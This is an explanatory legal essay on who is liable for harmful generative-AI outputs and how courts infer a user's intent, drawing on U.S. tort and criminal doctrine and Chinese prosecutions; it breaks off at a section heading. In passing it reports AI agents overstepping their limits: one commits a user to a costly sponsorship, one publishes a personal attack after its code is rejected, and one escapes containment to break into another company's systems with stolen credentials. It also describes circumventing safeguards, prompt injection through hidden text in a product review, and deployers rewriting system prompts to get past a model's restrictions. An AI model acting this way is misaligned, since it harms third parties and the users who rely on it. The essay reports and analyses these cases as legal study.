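# Deliberate and accidental harmful AI outputs: who is liable, and what shows a user's intent

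## The parties, the range of user intent, and the basic rules of fault

Generative AI systems produce text, images, sound and computer code on a person's instructions. Some of them, called agents, also carry out tasks such as sending messages, changing files or making bookings. Their outputs can harm people, for example when a chatbot gives wrong medical advice or someone uses a cloned voice to commit fraud. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a study of mock jurors in the United States, notes that under current tort law an AI system is not a legal person, so it cannot be a defendant, bear fault or pay compensation. A court therefore has to trace the harm to people and companies, and often has to consider what each of them intended.

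### Who the parties are

A hypothetical shop sells household goods and runs a chatbot on its website. The shop did not train the language model that generates the chatbot's text. It pays an AI company for access and adds its own instructions about what to recommend. A customer asks how to clear a blocked drain. The chatbot recommends two of the shop's products, one straight after the other, and together they give off a toxic gas. The customer has gone out by then, and the gas injures a lodger.

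The AI company here is the developer, the organisation that trains the model. The shop is the deployer, the organisation that offers the model to users in a product or service. The customer, who gives the system its instructions, is the user, and the lodger, who never used the chatbot, is a third-party victim. In real cases, one party often has more than one role. OpenAI is both developer and deployer, because it trains the models behind ChatGPT and offers the product to the public. A customer who had stayed at home and breathed the gas would have been both user and victim.

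Hilbert (2026), in *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows*, treats an AI output as the joint result of several people's choices. The developer chooses the training data and what the training rewards, and so is responsible for the model's general tendencies and known failings. The deployer chooses the application, the audience, the warnings and many of the safeguards (the training, filters and account rules meant to stop harmful outputs). The user writes the prompts. Hilbert includes ordinary prompts, "deliberate elicitation" and misuse in the user's part, and holds the user responsible for ignoring warnings and for using the system to do harm.

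The division of liability between developer and deployer is the least settled. Nguyen and colleagues leave it mostly to contract law, because two corporations can bargain over who bears the risk. That may be true of the shop and the AI company, but it does not help the lodger decide whom to sue. The American Law Institute, whose Restatements summarise American common law for the courts, began a project on AI liability in 2024. In The ALI Adviser's *Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, the project's reporter, Mark Geistfeld, lists the division of responsibility along the supply chain among the hard questions and says that there was not yet enough case law to restate. The project covers only bodily injury and property damage.

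### Wanting the output and wanting the harm

Discussions of misuse often confuse whether the user wanted the output with whether the user wanted the harm. In the drain example, the user wanted neither. A novelist who asks the same chatbot which products give off a poisonous gas, for a murder scene, wants the output but does not want to harm anyone. A customer who asks because he wants to poison the lodger wants both. A user may also want the harm without having sought the output, as when a customer asks an honest question about a drain, receives the dangerous combination unprompted, and decides to use it to hurt someone.

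Deliberate elicitation means using the system to obtain a harmful output, and an accidental harmful output is one the user did not seek. Both terms describe only whether the user sought the output, not what the user hoped would happen afterwards.

Five situations cover most of the range. In the simplest, the user asks a harmless question and gets a wrong and dangerous answer, as the shop's customer did. In Hilbert's example, a chatbot deployed as a health service answers a neutral health question with dangerous misinformation. The user wanted neither the output nor the harm, so Hilbert looks for fault in the companies' decisions to answer the question at all, to use a model prone to making things up, and to deploy it where errors hurt people. The victim will have difficulty proving the case because nobody can trace the answer to a particular setting in the model.

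The same situation arises when agents take actions rather than give answers. *Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) recounts a *New York Times* report about Sebastian Heyneman, who asked an agent to arrange a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to a corporate sponsorship of 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. Heyneman had asked only for the outreach. He could not pay for the sponsorship, and eventually paid nearly 4,000 euros to attend. In another of Yao's cases, a software maintainer reported that a coding agent had published a personal attack on the maintainer after its code was rejected. The agent's operator had reportedly given it wide freedom, including to blog, and had not read the post before it went out. Neither user sought the harmful step, though the operator looks more careless than Heyneman.

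Intent is harder to judge when a request is ambiguous. A parent of small children and a poisoner could both ask, "Which of your products are dangerous to mix?" Yao sees a similar problem in instructions to agents, where Heyneman's request for broad outreach could support an argument either way about what he had authorised. Intent is also hard to infer from what a system produces. Mukherjee and Chang (2025), in *Stochastic, Dynamic, Fluid Autonomy in Agentic AI*, point out that the user sets the overall objective but the agent's course varies by chance, so two people with the same research question can receive quite different reports. A harmful output is therefore weak evidence, by itself, that the user wanted one.

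In an open request, the customer asks how to make the lodger ill with the cleaning products under the sink. The customer clearly wants the output and probably wants the harm, although someone joking, writing a story or testing the system's safety could ask the same question.

In the next case, the chatbot refuses and the user persists, perhaps by saying that the request is for a novel, splitting the question into innocent-looking parts, or asking again until the chatbot answers. This is circumvention, which means getting a harmful output by working around safeguards, whether or not the chatbot first refused. A refusal puts the user on notice, so persistence is good evidence that the user wanted the output. It is weaker evidence that the user wanted the harm, because curious people persist too. Hilbert asks whether the user's instructions dominated the harmful output and whether the user got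 around reasonable safeguards. If the safeguards were already inadequate, the company stays liable.

Last, someone else may have planted the instruction, an attack called prompt injection. Suppose a stranger posts a product review on the shop's website with hidden text telling any chatbot that reads the page to recommend the two products together. The customer's question is as innocent as in the original example, and the two events look identical to the customer, but now a person outside the conversation wanted the output and perhaps the injury.

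### Deliberate requests without blame

Developers and outside laboratories employ people to look for harmful outputs so that someone can fix the weaknesses that cause them. These testers openly ask for harmful content, persist after refusals and sometimes switch the safeguards off. The written record of their conduct looks the same as a malicious user's, although their purpose is different.

A good purpose does not excuse carelessness. Hilbert describes a cybersecurity agent that its operator ran with the safety classifiers disabled to measure what it could do. The agent escaped its containment and used stolen credentials to enter an unconnected company's systems, in a campaign of about 17,600 recorded actions over four and a half days. On that account, the operator wanted risky behaviour inside the test but did not want a break-in outside it. A court can decide whether the containment was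 good enough without finding any bad intent.

A person in crisis who asks a chatbot about ways to end their life wants the output and may, in that hour, want the harm as well. But that person is also the one who gets hurt, so calling the request "misuse" treats the victim as the wrongdoer. Hilbert cites an OpenAI estimate that 0.07% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week show signs of psychosis or mania, which at 900 million weekly users comes to 630,000 people. Hilbert argues that a company that deploys its system to that many vulnerable users bears more of the responsibility. The estimate supports the claim that such users are foreseeable, but it counts signs of illness in conversations and cannot show that a chatbot caused any particular injury.

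### Crime, tort and proof

A harmful output can lead to a prosecution, a lawsuit or both. Only the government brings criminal cases, as the U.S. Courts' *Criminal Cases* page explains, and it must prove guilt beyond a reasonable doubt. Most serious crimes require mens rea, a particular state of mind such as purpose, knowledge or recklessness.

A tort is a civil wrong. The Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* (2023) defines it as an act or omission that causes legally recognised harm to persons or property. The injured person brings the case, and the usual remedy is money. The standard of proof is lower than in a criminal case. Under the civil jury instruction of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, jurors need only find a claim "more probably true than not true". The same evidence of the customer's intentions might therefore be enough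 to win the lodger damages but not enough for a conviction.

Most tort claims do not require intent. Negligence requires that the defendant owed the victim a duty and breached it, and that the breach caused an injury of a kind the law recognises. Courts are wary of negligence claims for purely financial loss, such as when an AI system costs somebody revenue but causes no bodily injury or property damage.

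Causation has two parts. A breach is a factual cause of an injury if the injury would not have happened without it. It is a proximate cause if the connection was direct enough to justify liability, which usually means that the defendant could have anticipated the injury. Nguyen and colleagues taught their participants the difference with the example of a pensioner who loses benefits to identity theft. His staying alive is a factual cause of the loss, because there would have been nothing to steal if he had died before retirement, but it is neither careless nor a foreseeable route to theft. Posting his Social Security number online is a factual cause, careless, and a foreseeable route to theft, so it counts as fault.

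Foreseeability is hard to apply to AI systems because a developer cannot predict which falsehood a model will invent for a given question, and a user cannot predict every step that an agent will take. Hilbert would ask instead whether the category of harm was foreseeable. A shop can foresee that a chatbot will sometimes give dangerous advice about chemicals, even if nobody foresaw the particular recommendation. Yao accepts that this approach can establish a duty of care, but objects that it leaves open how much of the fault belongs to each party. California's AB 316, a statute that Yao cites, bars anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from pleading its autonomous operation as a standalone defence.

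A user's bad intent can also affect causation. A superseding cause is a later act so dominant that it relieves the earlier wrongdoer of liability. *Operational Agency* (2026), which discusses systems that infringe copyright, argues that a malicious user's prompt can be a superseding cause, while a naive user's case points strongly to the developer's liability. Even when the user is malicious, the paper argues, the developer may be partly liable for negligently building a tool so easy to exploit.

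Strict liability requires neither intent nor carelessness. Its best-known form is products liability, which lets a person injured by a defective product recover from the commercial seller without proving negligence. The victim must still prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the injury. Intentional torts such as battery do require intent, and they carry a greater risk of punitive damages, which go beyond compensation.

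### Dividing one award

Suppose that the lodger sues, and a jury puts the loss at $100,000. It assigns 10% of the fault to the lodger, who smelled the gas and stayed in the room, 60% to the customer, who ignored the warnings on both bottles, and 30% to the company. (Treat the shop and the AI company as one defendant for the arithmetic.)

Under comparative fault, the lodger's 10% share of the fault reduces the award to $90,000. Under contributory negligence, any fault by the victim bars recovery, so the lodger gets nothing. *Contributory Negligence/Comparative Fault Laws in All 50 States* (2018, updated June 2026), a survey by the law firm Matthiesen, Wickert & Lehrer, lists four states and the District of Columbia that still generally apply contributory negligence. Ten states use pure comparative fault, under which even a victim who is 99% at fault can recover 1% of the damages. Most of the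 others reduce the award but bar recovery once the victim's share of the fault reaches a threshold, which is 50% in ten states and 51% in twenty-five. South Dakota compares fault only when the victim's fault was slight. The firm warns that some states apply these rules only to negligence and not to product liability cases.

The Stanford law professor Nora Freeman Engstrom told The Wall Street Journal, in *Comparative-Negligence Laws & Car-Accident Claims* (2026), that fault cut-offs create a "knife-edge problem" in which a victim who is 49.9% at fault may recover a substantial sum, while one who is 50.1% at fault gets nothing.

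A different set of rules determines what the company owes. Under several liability, each defendant pays only its own share, so the company owes $30,000 and the customer $60,000. Under joint and several liability, the lodger may collect the whole $90,000 from either of them. A company that pays it all often has a right to reimbursement from the customer (Justia, *Injury and Accident Law*), but that right is worth little if the customer has no money. Many states have abolished or restricted joint and several liability, and the American Law Institute (2000) set out separate tracks for the competing rules. One track divides an uncollectible share among the remaining parties in proportion to their fault. If the customer is penniless, the company and the lodger split the missing $60,000 three to one, so the company pays another $45,000 and the lodger goes without $15,000. Another track imposes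 joint liability only on a defendant whose fault reaches a threshold, often 51%.

| Rule | Lodger recovers if the customer can pay | Lodger recovers if the customer has no money |
|---|---|---|
| Comparative fault with several liability | $90,000 | $30,000 |
| Comparative fault with joint and several liability | $90,000 | $90,000 |
| The same, with reallocation of uncollectible shares | $90,000 | $75,000 |
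| Comparative fault, with joint liability only at 51% fault or more | $90,000 | $30,000 |
| Contributory negligence | $0 | $0 |

Evidence of the customer's intent affects these amounts through the percentages of fault the jury assigns. Suppose a chat record persuades the jury to move ten points of fault from the company to a customer who has no money. Under several liability, the lodger loses $10,000. Under joint and several liability, the lodger loses nothing as long as the company keeps some share of the fault. If the company's share falls to zero, it owes nothing.

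A user's fault matters more when the user is also the victim. If the customer had stayed at home and breathed the gas, the 60% fault for ignoring the labels would cut the customer's own award to $40,000 in a state with pure comparative fault and to nothing in nearly all the others, even if the company had been careless.

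## What a user or a company must have intended

A jury can divide fault for the lodger's injury without finding that anyone intended it. Criminal charges and some civil claims also require proof that a particular defendant had a particular state of mind when typing the request, keeping the output, sending it on or selling the system.

### Four states of mind behind one answer

American lawyers mostly describe states of mind in the terms of the Model Penal Code, a template for criminal statutes that the American Law Institute published in 1962 and many states have drawn on. A person acts purposely if their goal is to cause the harm, and knowingly if they are aware that the harm is practically certain. A person acts recklessly by consciously disregarding a substantial and unjustifiable risk, and negligently by failing to notice such a risk when they should have. For recklessness and negligence,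 the Code also requires a gross departure from how a sensible person would behave, so criminal negligence takes more than the ordinary carelessness that supports a lawsuit.

Suppose that five of the shop's customers get the chatbot's dangerous answer about the drain, and each forwards it to a lodger, who follows it and breathes the gas. The first knew the mixture was poisonous and forwarded the answer to hurt the lodger, and so acted with purpose. The second only wanted a clear drain, but had seen the same mixture fill the same small bathroom with gas and knew it would hurt anyone there, and so acted with knowledge. The third noticed the warnings on both bottles, thought there might be a danger, and sent the answer anyway, which is recklessness. The fourth never looked at the bottles, and was negligent if that failure was serious enough. The fifth, whose bottles carried no warnings, might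 have no guilty state of mind.

The chat records of all five could be identical, so an investigator would have to find the difference in the labels, in earlier accidents, or in what the customer told friends about the lodger.

*The Reasonable Person Standard for AI* (2024) describes wilful blindness as avoiding full knowledge for fear of the trouble it would bring, and notes that the law punishes it more severely than innocent ignorance. Under the Model Penal Code, a person who is aware of a high probability that a fact exists counts as knowing it, unless they actually believe that it does not. A customer who suspects the bottles and tapes over the labels before reading them is therefore closer to the second customer than to the fourth. The paper also raises the question of whose mind a court should examine when a person hands a controversial decision to an AI system.

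### What each kind of wrong requires

Direct copyright infringement requires no guilty state of mind. *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (Ayres and Balkin, 2024) explains that intent affects only the damages, which can reach $150,000 per work for wilful infringement. A user who asks for a cheerful cartoon mouse, gets a close copy of a famous one and posts it may be liable without having recognised it. American courts do ask who made the copy. In Cartoon Network v. CSC Holdings (2008), the federal appeals court in New York held that customers who pressed the record button on a remote video recorder made the copies, and the cable company that ran the machines did not. It is unsettled whether someone who types a prompt also makes the copy, since the cable customer picked a particular programme and the user may have had no particular picture in mind.

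Defamation requires some fault about the truth of the statement. A private person suing over a false accusation must usually show at least negligence. A public figure must show "actual malice", which means knowing that the statement was false or recklessly disregarding whether it was, with or without spite. Ayres and Balkin would treat a user as acting with actual malice if the user designs a prompt to produce damaging material about a public figure, whether or not it is true. They think other users should know that a model asked to list somebody's crimes may invent some, and should check before publishing. That duty could shrink as models become more reliable.

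To convict someone of making a threat, prosecutors must prove at least recklessness. Billy Counterman had sent hundreds of Facebook messages to a singer he had never met, and in Counterman v. Colorado (2023) the US Supreme Court held that the state had to prove he had some awareness that others could find the messages threatening. Proving that he consciously disregarded a substantial risk of this was enough. Suppose a creditor tells an AI agent to chase a late payment and the agent threatens the debtor with violence. If that possibility never occurred to the creditor, the creditor was not reckless, even if using the agent this way was foolish. A creditor who had seen the agent threaten the previous debtor and left it running was probably reckless.

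Intimate-image offences require knowledge or intent, but statutes differ on which acts that requirement applies to. The federal TAKE IT DOWN Act, which became law in May 2025, makes it a crime to knowingly publish a realistic fake intimate image of an identifiable adult without consent, with exceptions such as matters of public concern. The publisher must also have intended or caused harm, so a person who posts the image as a joke can be guilty if it harms the subject. If the subject is a minor, the prosecution must instead prove that the publisher intended to abuse, humiliate, harass or degrade the child, or to arouse somebody sexually. The Act does not criminalise making an image without showing it to anyone.

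English law can apply before an image is published. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 added two offences to the Sexual Offences Act 2003, one for intentionally creating a purported intimate image of an adult and one for intentionally requesting its creation. Both require that the person depicted did not consent and that the defendant did not reasonably believe they had. A defendant must therefore have meant to make or request the image, but can be guilty even if they believed the person consented, if that belief was unreasonable. Creating and publishing were less separate in the cases over xAI's Grok, where users could ask for an image in a public thread and the system would post the result there.

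Federal law on sexual images of children requires that the defendant knowingly produced, received, distributed or possessed them. It also covers computer-generated pictures that a viewer could not tell from photographs of a real child. The defendant must also know what the images show. In United States v. X-Citement Video (1994), the Supreme Court read an older child-pornography statute to require that the defendant knew both that the material was sexually explicit and that it showed a minor. Someone who downloads a mislabelled folder does not know this until they open it.

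### When the system refuses

A user can commit a crime even if the safeguards block the output. Under the Model Penal Code, an attempt requires a purpose to commit the crime and a substantial step towards it that strongly corroborates that purpose. Impossibility is no defence if the conduct would have been a crime had the facts been as the defendant believed. Someone who asks an image generator for a sexual picture of a child, believing that it will comply, could therefore be guilty of an attempt even if it refuses.

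How far a single prompt goes towards a crime depends on the crime. If the crime is producing an illegal image, the prompt is the last step the user needs to take. A user who asks which products to mix to poison a lodger still has to buy them, mix them and get the lodger into the room. A court could easily treat that question as mere preparation, although it would be powerful evidence if the user then went ahead. The US has no general federal law of attempt, so federal prosecutors need a statute that covers attempts at the particular offence, as the federal child-image laws do. The English offence of requesting an intimate image applies whether or not anybody makes the image, so on an ordinary reading of "request", a user commits it even if the chatbot refuses.

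Attempt requires purpose, even where a lesser state of mind would be enough for the completed crime. An ambiguous prompt is therefore a weak basis for an attempt charge, and the AI's refusal to answer it adds little evidence of intent, because filters also refuse innocent requests from nurses, novelists and worried parents.

Purpose is also different from motive. A safety tester who generates an illegal image in order to report the weakness still produces it knowingly. Unless a statute exempts the work, whether the tester is charged depends on the prosecutor's judgement.

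### When nobody asked for the illegal output

If a user asks for a picture of a family at the beach and the generator returns a sexual image of a child, the user has committed no offence by typing the request, because producing and possessing such an image are crimes only if done knowingly. Once the user has seen the image, they know what it is, and keeping it can become a crime.

Federal law gives such a person a narrow defence to a possession charge. The defendant must have had fewer than three such images and, promptly and in good faith, either taken reasonable steps to destroy them or reported them to the police, without letting anybody else see them. English law has a similar defence for a person who received the image without asking for it and did not keep it for an unreasonable time. Both defences concern what happened after the image arrived. A user who gets one illegal picture by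 accident and deletes it that evening has a good defence. If the same user saves it to a phone, it no longer matters that the picture arrived by accident, and sending it to a friend is distribution.

Automatic storage complicates this because the provider may keep the picture in the account's history after the user closes the window. In United States v. Kuchinski (2006), the Ninth Circuit considered images that a web browser had saved on a man's computer without his knowledge. It held that, without other evidence of control, the government could not charge him with possessing files he did not know about and could not control. The same reasoning would protect a user who did not know that the provider had kept a copy. It would help less if the user had often gone back to old conversations.

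Other wrongs follow the same pattern but require different levels of fault. A false accusation in a private chat does little harm to its subject until the user repeats it, and the user's fault then depends on how carefully they checked it. A user who posts a copy of a protected character can be liable even if they didn't ask for it, because liability doesn't require knowledge. For fake intimate images of adults, the federal crime is knowingly publishing them, whether or not the user asked for the image.

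### Whose knowledge counts inside a company

The law does not treat a model as having a mind, so if a wrong requires knowledge, the claimant must find a person who had that knowledge. The usual rule making employers liable for their employees' wrongs does not solve this problem. As *Report of the 1st Workshop on Generative AI and Law* (2023) points out, the rule applies only if the employee committed a wrong, which often depends on what the employee intended. If a chatbot takes the employee's place, there may be no intention to attribute to the employer.

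Courts already convict organisations, which have no minds of their own. Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, cite corporate crime as evidence that courts often construct legal intent from conduct and context. Under US federal law, a company can be guilty of a crime that an employee commits within the scope of the job, meaning at least partly to benefit the company. The case is harder when each employee knows only some of the facts. Suppose that an engineer at the AI company knows only that the model sometimes recommends incompatible chemicals in testing, and a salesperson knows only that the shop will use it to advise on drain cleaners. In United States v. Bank of New England (1987), the First Circuit, the federal appeals court in Boston, allowed a jury to add together what different employees knew. In a 2010 fraud case against the contractor Science Applications International,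 the federal appeals court in Washington refused to find that a company had guilty knowledge by combining what innocent employees each knew. A claimant has a much stronger case with a memo showing that one manager knew both facts and released the product.

A company with hundreds of millions of users may be practically certain, and so know in the ordinary sense, that its system will give somebody a dangerous answer this week. But if that counted as knowledge of each injury, every large carmaker would be an intentional wrongdoer, since some of its cars will certainly kill people. The American Law Institute's modern restatement of tort law therefore suggests limiting this kind of knowledge to harm to a particular victim or a small class of people in one place.

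Hilbert approaches the same problem by comparing AI developers to dice manufacturers. A manufacturer who sells a die that can land only one way intends that result. A manufacturer of a fair die chooses the range of results but no particular roll, so its fault lies in how it designed the range and in what it knew, or should have known, about the rare bad results. The comparison explains why random output does not excuse a company. It is less helpful for judging the degree of fault, because developers know only roughly how often a model produces a given kind of harm, and each update changes the odds.

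### Helping someone else do wrong

When the user meant to do harm, the claimant may argue that the company aided and abetted the user. The Supreme Court has considered three versions of that argument since 2023 and rejected them all. None of the cases involved AI.

In Twitter v. Taamneh (2023), relatives of a man killed in an Islamic State attack on an Istanbul nightclub sued Twitter, Facebook and Google. They argued that the companies had known for years that the group used their services to recruit and raise money, and had done too little to remove it. The Supreme Court unanimously held that this did not make the companies liable under the federal anti-terrorism statute. Aiding and abetting required conscious and culpable participation in the wrong, and the companies had treated the group much like other users, at arm's length and largely without paying attention. The plaintiffs had also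 shown no link between the companies' help and this attack. The justices added that the answer might change if a business provided routine services in an unusual way or sold something especially dangerous. They cited a 1943 case about a drug company that had mailed a doctor far more morphine than a normal practice would use.

Smith & Wesson v. Mexico (2025) concerned a more dangerous product. Mexico alleged that American gun manufacturers knew some dealers were illegally selling weapons that reached drug cartels, and kept supplying those dealers. The Court, again unanimous, rejected the claim. An accomplice has to take part in the crime and want it to succeed. Mexico had not identified particular criminal sales that the manufacturers assisted, and failing to police dealers more strictly was indifference at most.

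General awareness of misuse is therefore not enough. An AI company is not an accomplice to each fraud merely because it knows criminals use its model to write phishing emails. The plaintiffs in Cox Communications v. Sony Music had more specific evidence. According to Harness IP's *The Supreme Court Narrows Contributory Copyright Liability for ISPs* (2026), the record companies relied on more than 163,000 infringement notices. They argued that Cox, an internet provider, knowingly kept repeat infringers online for their subscription fees while it cut off customers who failed to pay. A jury awarded them $1 billion.

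The Supreme Court ruled for Cox on 25 March 2026. Morrison Foerster's *Supreme Court Narrows Internet Service Providers' Potential Liability for Contributory Copyright Infringement* quotes the opinion as saying that a provider is contributorily liable "only if it intended that the provided service be used for infringement". Sterne Kessler's *Supreme Court Reshapes Contributory Copyright Liability in Cox v. Sony Music* explains that a copyright owner can prove that intent only by showing that the provider encouraged the infringement or supplied a service tailored to it. Continuing to serve known infringers is not enough. Every justice agreed with the result, but AIPLA's *Supreme Court Issues Unanimous Decision in Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music* (2026) reports that Justice Sotomayor wrote separately to argue for keeping a broader test, under which a material contribution to the infringement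 can be enough.

Notifying a company that one account is infringing therefore does not prove the intent that contributory copyright liability requires. Knobbe Martens' *The Supreme Court Reins in ISP Copyright Liability* discusses possible implications for generative AI services, and a developer whose customers copy protected works will rely on the decision. It may not protect the developer fully, because Cox carried other people's files, whereas an AI company's model generates the copy. The copyright owner can therefore try to sue the company as a direct infringer and avoid the question of intent.

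Outside copyright, notice can matter more. Under Taamneh, strong evidence of knowledge can make up for weaker evidence of assistance, and vice versa. Suppose a moderator reads a customer's plan to poison a named lodger but leaves the account open, and the chatbot then explains the doses. The company now knows of a specific plan and has given specific help. The claimant would still have to show that somebody at the company took part culpably and was not merely slow or incompetent. If the company instead closed the account but told nobody, it stopped helping, and the complaint becomes one of failure to warn. Plaintiffs suing over the shooting at Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, allege that OpenAI had flagged the attacker's account months earlier.

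Failure to warn is a negligence claim, so the claimant does not have to prove that the company wanted to help the user cause harm. Notice makes the harm foreseeable, which may be enough if the court finds that the company had a duty to act. Congress can also create a duty that begins with notice. The TAKE IT DOWN Act requires platforms that host users' content to remove an intimate image within 48 hours of a valid request from the person depicted, whatever the platform intended.

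### Ayres and Balkin's risky agents

Under these decisions, claimants must look for a guilty mind even where there may be none. Ayres and Balkin worry that rules requiring intention could therefore shield the use of AI from liability. They propose treating AI programs as risky agents without intentions, and holding the people and companies behind them to objective standards.

The law already has two ways to assign liability without proving an actual intention. It can ascribe an intention, as when it treats someone who knew that an injury was substantially certain as having intended it, or it can ignore intention and measure conduct against a reasonable person's. Ayres and Balkin would use both. They would presume that an AI program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions. Where the law would require recklessness, knowledge or purpose from a human, they would ask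 whether the people who designed, maintained and deployed the program behaved reasonably. Where the law is already stricter, as with the duties of a financial trustee, they would keep it as strict, so that nobody gets a lighter duty by replacing a human employee with software.

Ayres and Balkin base their justification on the purpose of subjective standards. Counterman protects speakers who might otherwise stay silent for fear of misjudging what the law allows. A program has no political liberty to protect, and fear of a lawsuit does not silence it. Ayres and Balkin reject the reply that listeners have rights too, because an audience's wish to hear deliberate lies about a politician does not excuse the person who tells them.

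Under this approach, a court hearing a defamation case would treat a model that invents somebody's criminal record as a badly designed product rather than a careless journalist. It would examine the choice of training data, the filters, the testing, the updates and any warnings, though warnings alone could not excuse a bad design. Companies would be liable for foreseeable misuse. A person who publishes the output would still be subject to the ordinary rules, because people have intentions.

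One reply, *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025), objects to what it calls the "duck test", the assumption that software which acts like an agent is an agent in law. The objection to the terminology is fair, but it does little to weaken Ayres and Balkin's argument, because they say that the responsible parties are always human beings and the organisations they run. In *Operational Agency*, Mukherjee and Chang (2026) think that systems this independent strain the doctrine of mens rea itself, and propose a new legal fiction to deal with them. In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) want AI agents designed to obey the law in the first place.

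Gervais and Nay cite Ayres and Balkin as an example of "metaphysical denial", the view that a system without consciousness cannot have intentions and that responsibility must always rest with a human. They respond that the law never needed consciousness to find intent. When two people sign a contract, a court looks at what their words conveyed, even if one of them privately thought it was a joke. A court could likewise treat an AI system's conduct as intentional for a particular legal purpose, then attribute it to a human or company. To show that the question is real, they tested whether agents keep pursuing an objective through repeated failures and whether they devise negotiating strategies that nobody programmed.

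The two positions are closer than that criticism suggests. Both reject legal personhood for AI, allow courts to ascribe intentions, and hold people and companies liable. They differ over whether the system's own behaviour should count as evidence of intent. However persistent an agent is, its behaviour is evidence about the agent and does not show what anyone at the company knew when they released it.

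Criminal punishment poses a more serious difficulty for Ayres and Balkin. They work through defamation and copyright, where the remedy is usually money. If a reasonableness standard replaced the knowledge requirement in a criminal statute, a company could be guilty of a serious offence through a mistake that would not convict a human being. Gervais and Nay also worry about turning criminal fault into strict liability, and would have prosecutors make targeted use of recklessness and endangerment offences. That seems better for criminal cases, because an executive who reads test results showing a grave danger and releases the system anyway has consciously disregarded a risk, and a prosecutor can prove this without attributing a mental state to the model.

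### The Alien Chat prosecution

A Chinese court found ordinary criminal intent in the makers of a chatbot from how they had configured it. Alien Chat was a companion app on which subscribers talked to AI characters. Its makers were deployers, since the language model came from an overseas company. The Yangtse Evening Post (扬子晚报) reports the trial court's findings in *国内首例AI服务提供者涉黄案”二审宣判，法院改判两被告人犯制作、传播淫秽物品牟利罪，刑期未变* (2026). The makers wrote and revised system prompts (the standing instructions that a deployer gives a model) to get past the model's moral restrictions so that it could continuously produce obscene content. They promoted the app with a ranking of popular characters and rewards for the people who created them, and took in more than 3.63 million yuan in membership fees.

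According to South China Morning Post's *Jailed Chinese AI chatbot developers appeal in landmark pornography case* (2026), the app had 116,000 registered users, 24,000 of them paying. Investigators sampled 12,495 chats by 150 paying users and classified 3,618 (29%) as obscene, and these came from 141 of the 150 users. The figures show that obscene chats were normal among paying users, but they exclude the larger group who paid nothing and cannot show whether the user or the character steered the chats toward obscenity. The rewritten prompts are much better evidence of what the developers wanted.

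In September 2025, a district court in Shanghai convicted two people of producing obscene material for profit and sentenced one to four years in prison and the other to eighteen months. Both appealed. The defence disputed whether the prompts had caused the obscene output, and asked for expert evidence and an experiment to test it. *China's First AI Pornography Case Is Adjourned at Second-Instance Trial* (Zhang, 2026) reported that the appeal court adjourned in January 2026 to obtain expert opinions. The defence lawyer Zhou Xiaoyang told the Southern Metropolis Daily that a second hearing followed in May, with an expert the court had chosen (网易, *大量用户跟AI聊天内容“涉黄”，App开发者、运营者被判刑；二审判决：罪名有调整，刑期不变*, 2026). Running the same model with and without the rewritten prompts would have tested causation directly, but the published accounts do not mention such a test.

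In its final judgment on 3 December 2026, the Shanghai No. 1 Intermediate People's Court changed the offence to producing and disseminating obscene material for profit and left both sentences unchanged. The defendants' families and Zhou reported the judgment without the court's reasons. The charge had already changed twice, according to 刘 (2026) in the Beijing News article *国内首起AI开发者涉黄获刑案二审宣判，罪名微调、刑期不变*. The police opened the case as illegal use of information networks, prosecutors charged dissemination, and the trial court convicted of production. The choice of offence matters because a conviction for production makes the company the author of text that a user's messages prompted, while one for dissemination alone would make it the distributor.

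A court in Yuyao, in eastern China, treated the company as the author of images that its users requested. Six people had altered a model to get round its restrictions and sold a service that generated more than 370,000 still images at users' request. They argued that the users had chosen the characters and typed the instructions. The Legal Daily's *训练”AI模型输出淫秽图片牟利，开发者获刑* (2026) reports that the court rejected this argument because the users acted within a framework the defendants had built, and the defendants had real control over the output. It sentenced them to between three years and one month and three years and ten months in prison, and nobody appealed.

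Chinese courts sometimes side with the company. Chambers' *Intellectual Property 2026* (2026) describes a copyright case from November 2025 in which another Shanghai court held the user liable for direct infringement and cleared the AI platform. The platform had a complaints procedure and copyright terms in its user agreement, and there was no evidence that it was at fault. The Alien Chat defendants, by contrast, had rewritten the system prompts themselves.

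## When misuse excuses the company

The makers of Alien Chat rewrote its instructions to get obscene output. Most AI companies install safeguards instead, and when someone is hurt they may argue that the user misused the product. The American rules on that defence come mainly from products liability, which developed around machinery, cars and household goods. According to K&L Gates' *AI Product Liability* (2026), early AI lawsuits are testing whether a consumer app is a product, and whether the harm came from a design defect, an inadequate warning or a foreseeable misuse.

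### Defective designs and missing warnings

A design defect is a flaw in a product's plan, so every unit has it. American courts mostly use one of two tests, or a mixture of them. Under the consumer expectations test, a product is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when using it in an intended or reasonably foreseeable way. In Soule v. General Motors (1994), California's Supreme Court confined the test to cases that jurors can judge from everyday experience. A customer who asks a shop's chatbot about a blocked drain does not expect instructions for making toxic gas, and jurors can see that without an expert. It is much less clear what an ordinary consumer expects of a chatbot after forty messages of coaxing.

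The risk-utility test compares the danger of a design with the cost of making it safer. Under the American Law Institute's 1998 restatement of products liability, the claimant must show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk, and that leaving it out made the product not reasonably safe. The shop could have checked every pair of recommended products against a list of incompatible chemicals, at little cost and without inconveniencing honest customers. Blocking every question about chemicals would be a poor alternative, because it would also turn away people trying to avoid the gas.

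States use different tests. Florida's Supreme Court, in Aubin v. Union Carbide (2015), kept the consumer expectations test and refused to make claimants prove an alternative design. California allows either that test or a risk-benefit test. Under the risk-benefit test in Barker v. Lull Engineering (1978), once a claimant shows that the design caused the injury, the company must prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks.

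A well-designed product can still be defective if the company gave no adequate warning of a risk it knew or should have known about. The claimant must also show that a proper warning would have prevented the injury. Failure to warn is therefore a useful claim for an honest user, or for a parent who would have taken the app away. It is a weak claim for a poisoner's victim, because the poisoner would have welcomed information about the danger.

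A warning does not excuse a danger that a reasonable design would have removed. In *AI Companies Should be Liable for the Illegal Conduct of AI Chatbots*, MacCarthy (2025) imagines a carmaker announcing that its brakes sometimes fail and advising drivers not to rely on them. MacCarthy argues that people will foreseeably ask chatbots medical and legal questions and act on the answers, so companies must either make those answers safe or stop giving them.

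### Whether a chatbot app is a product

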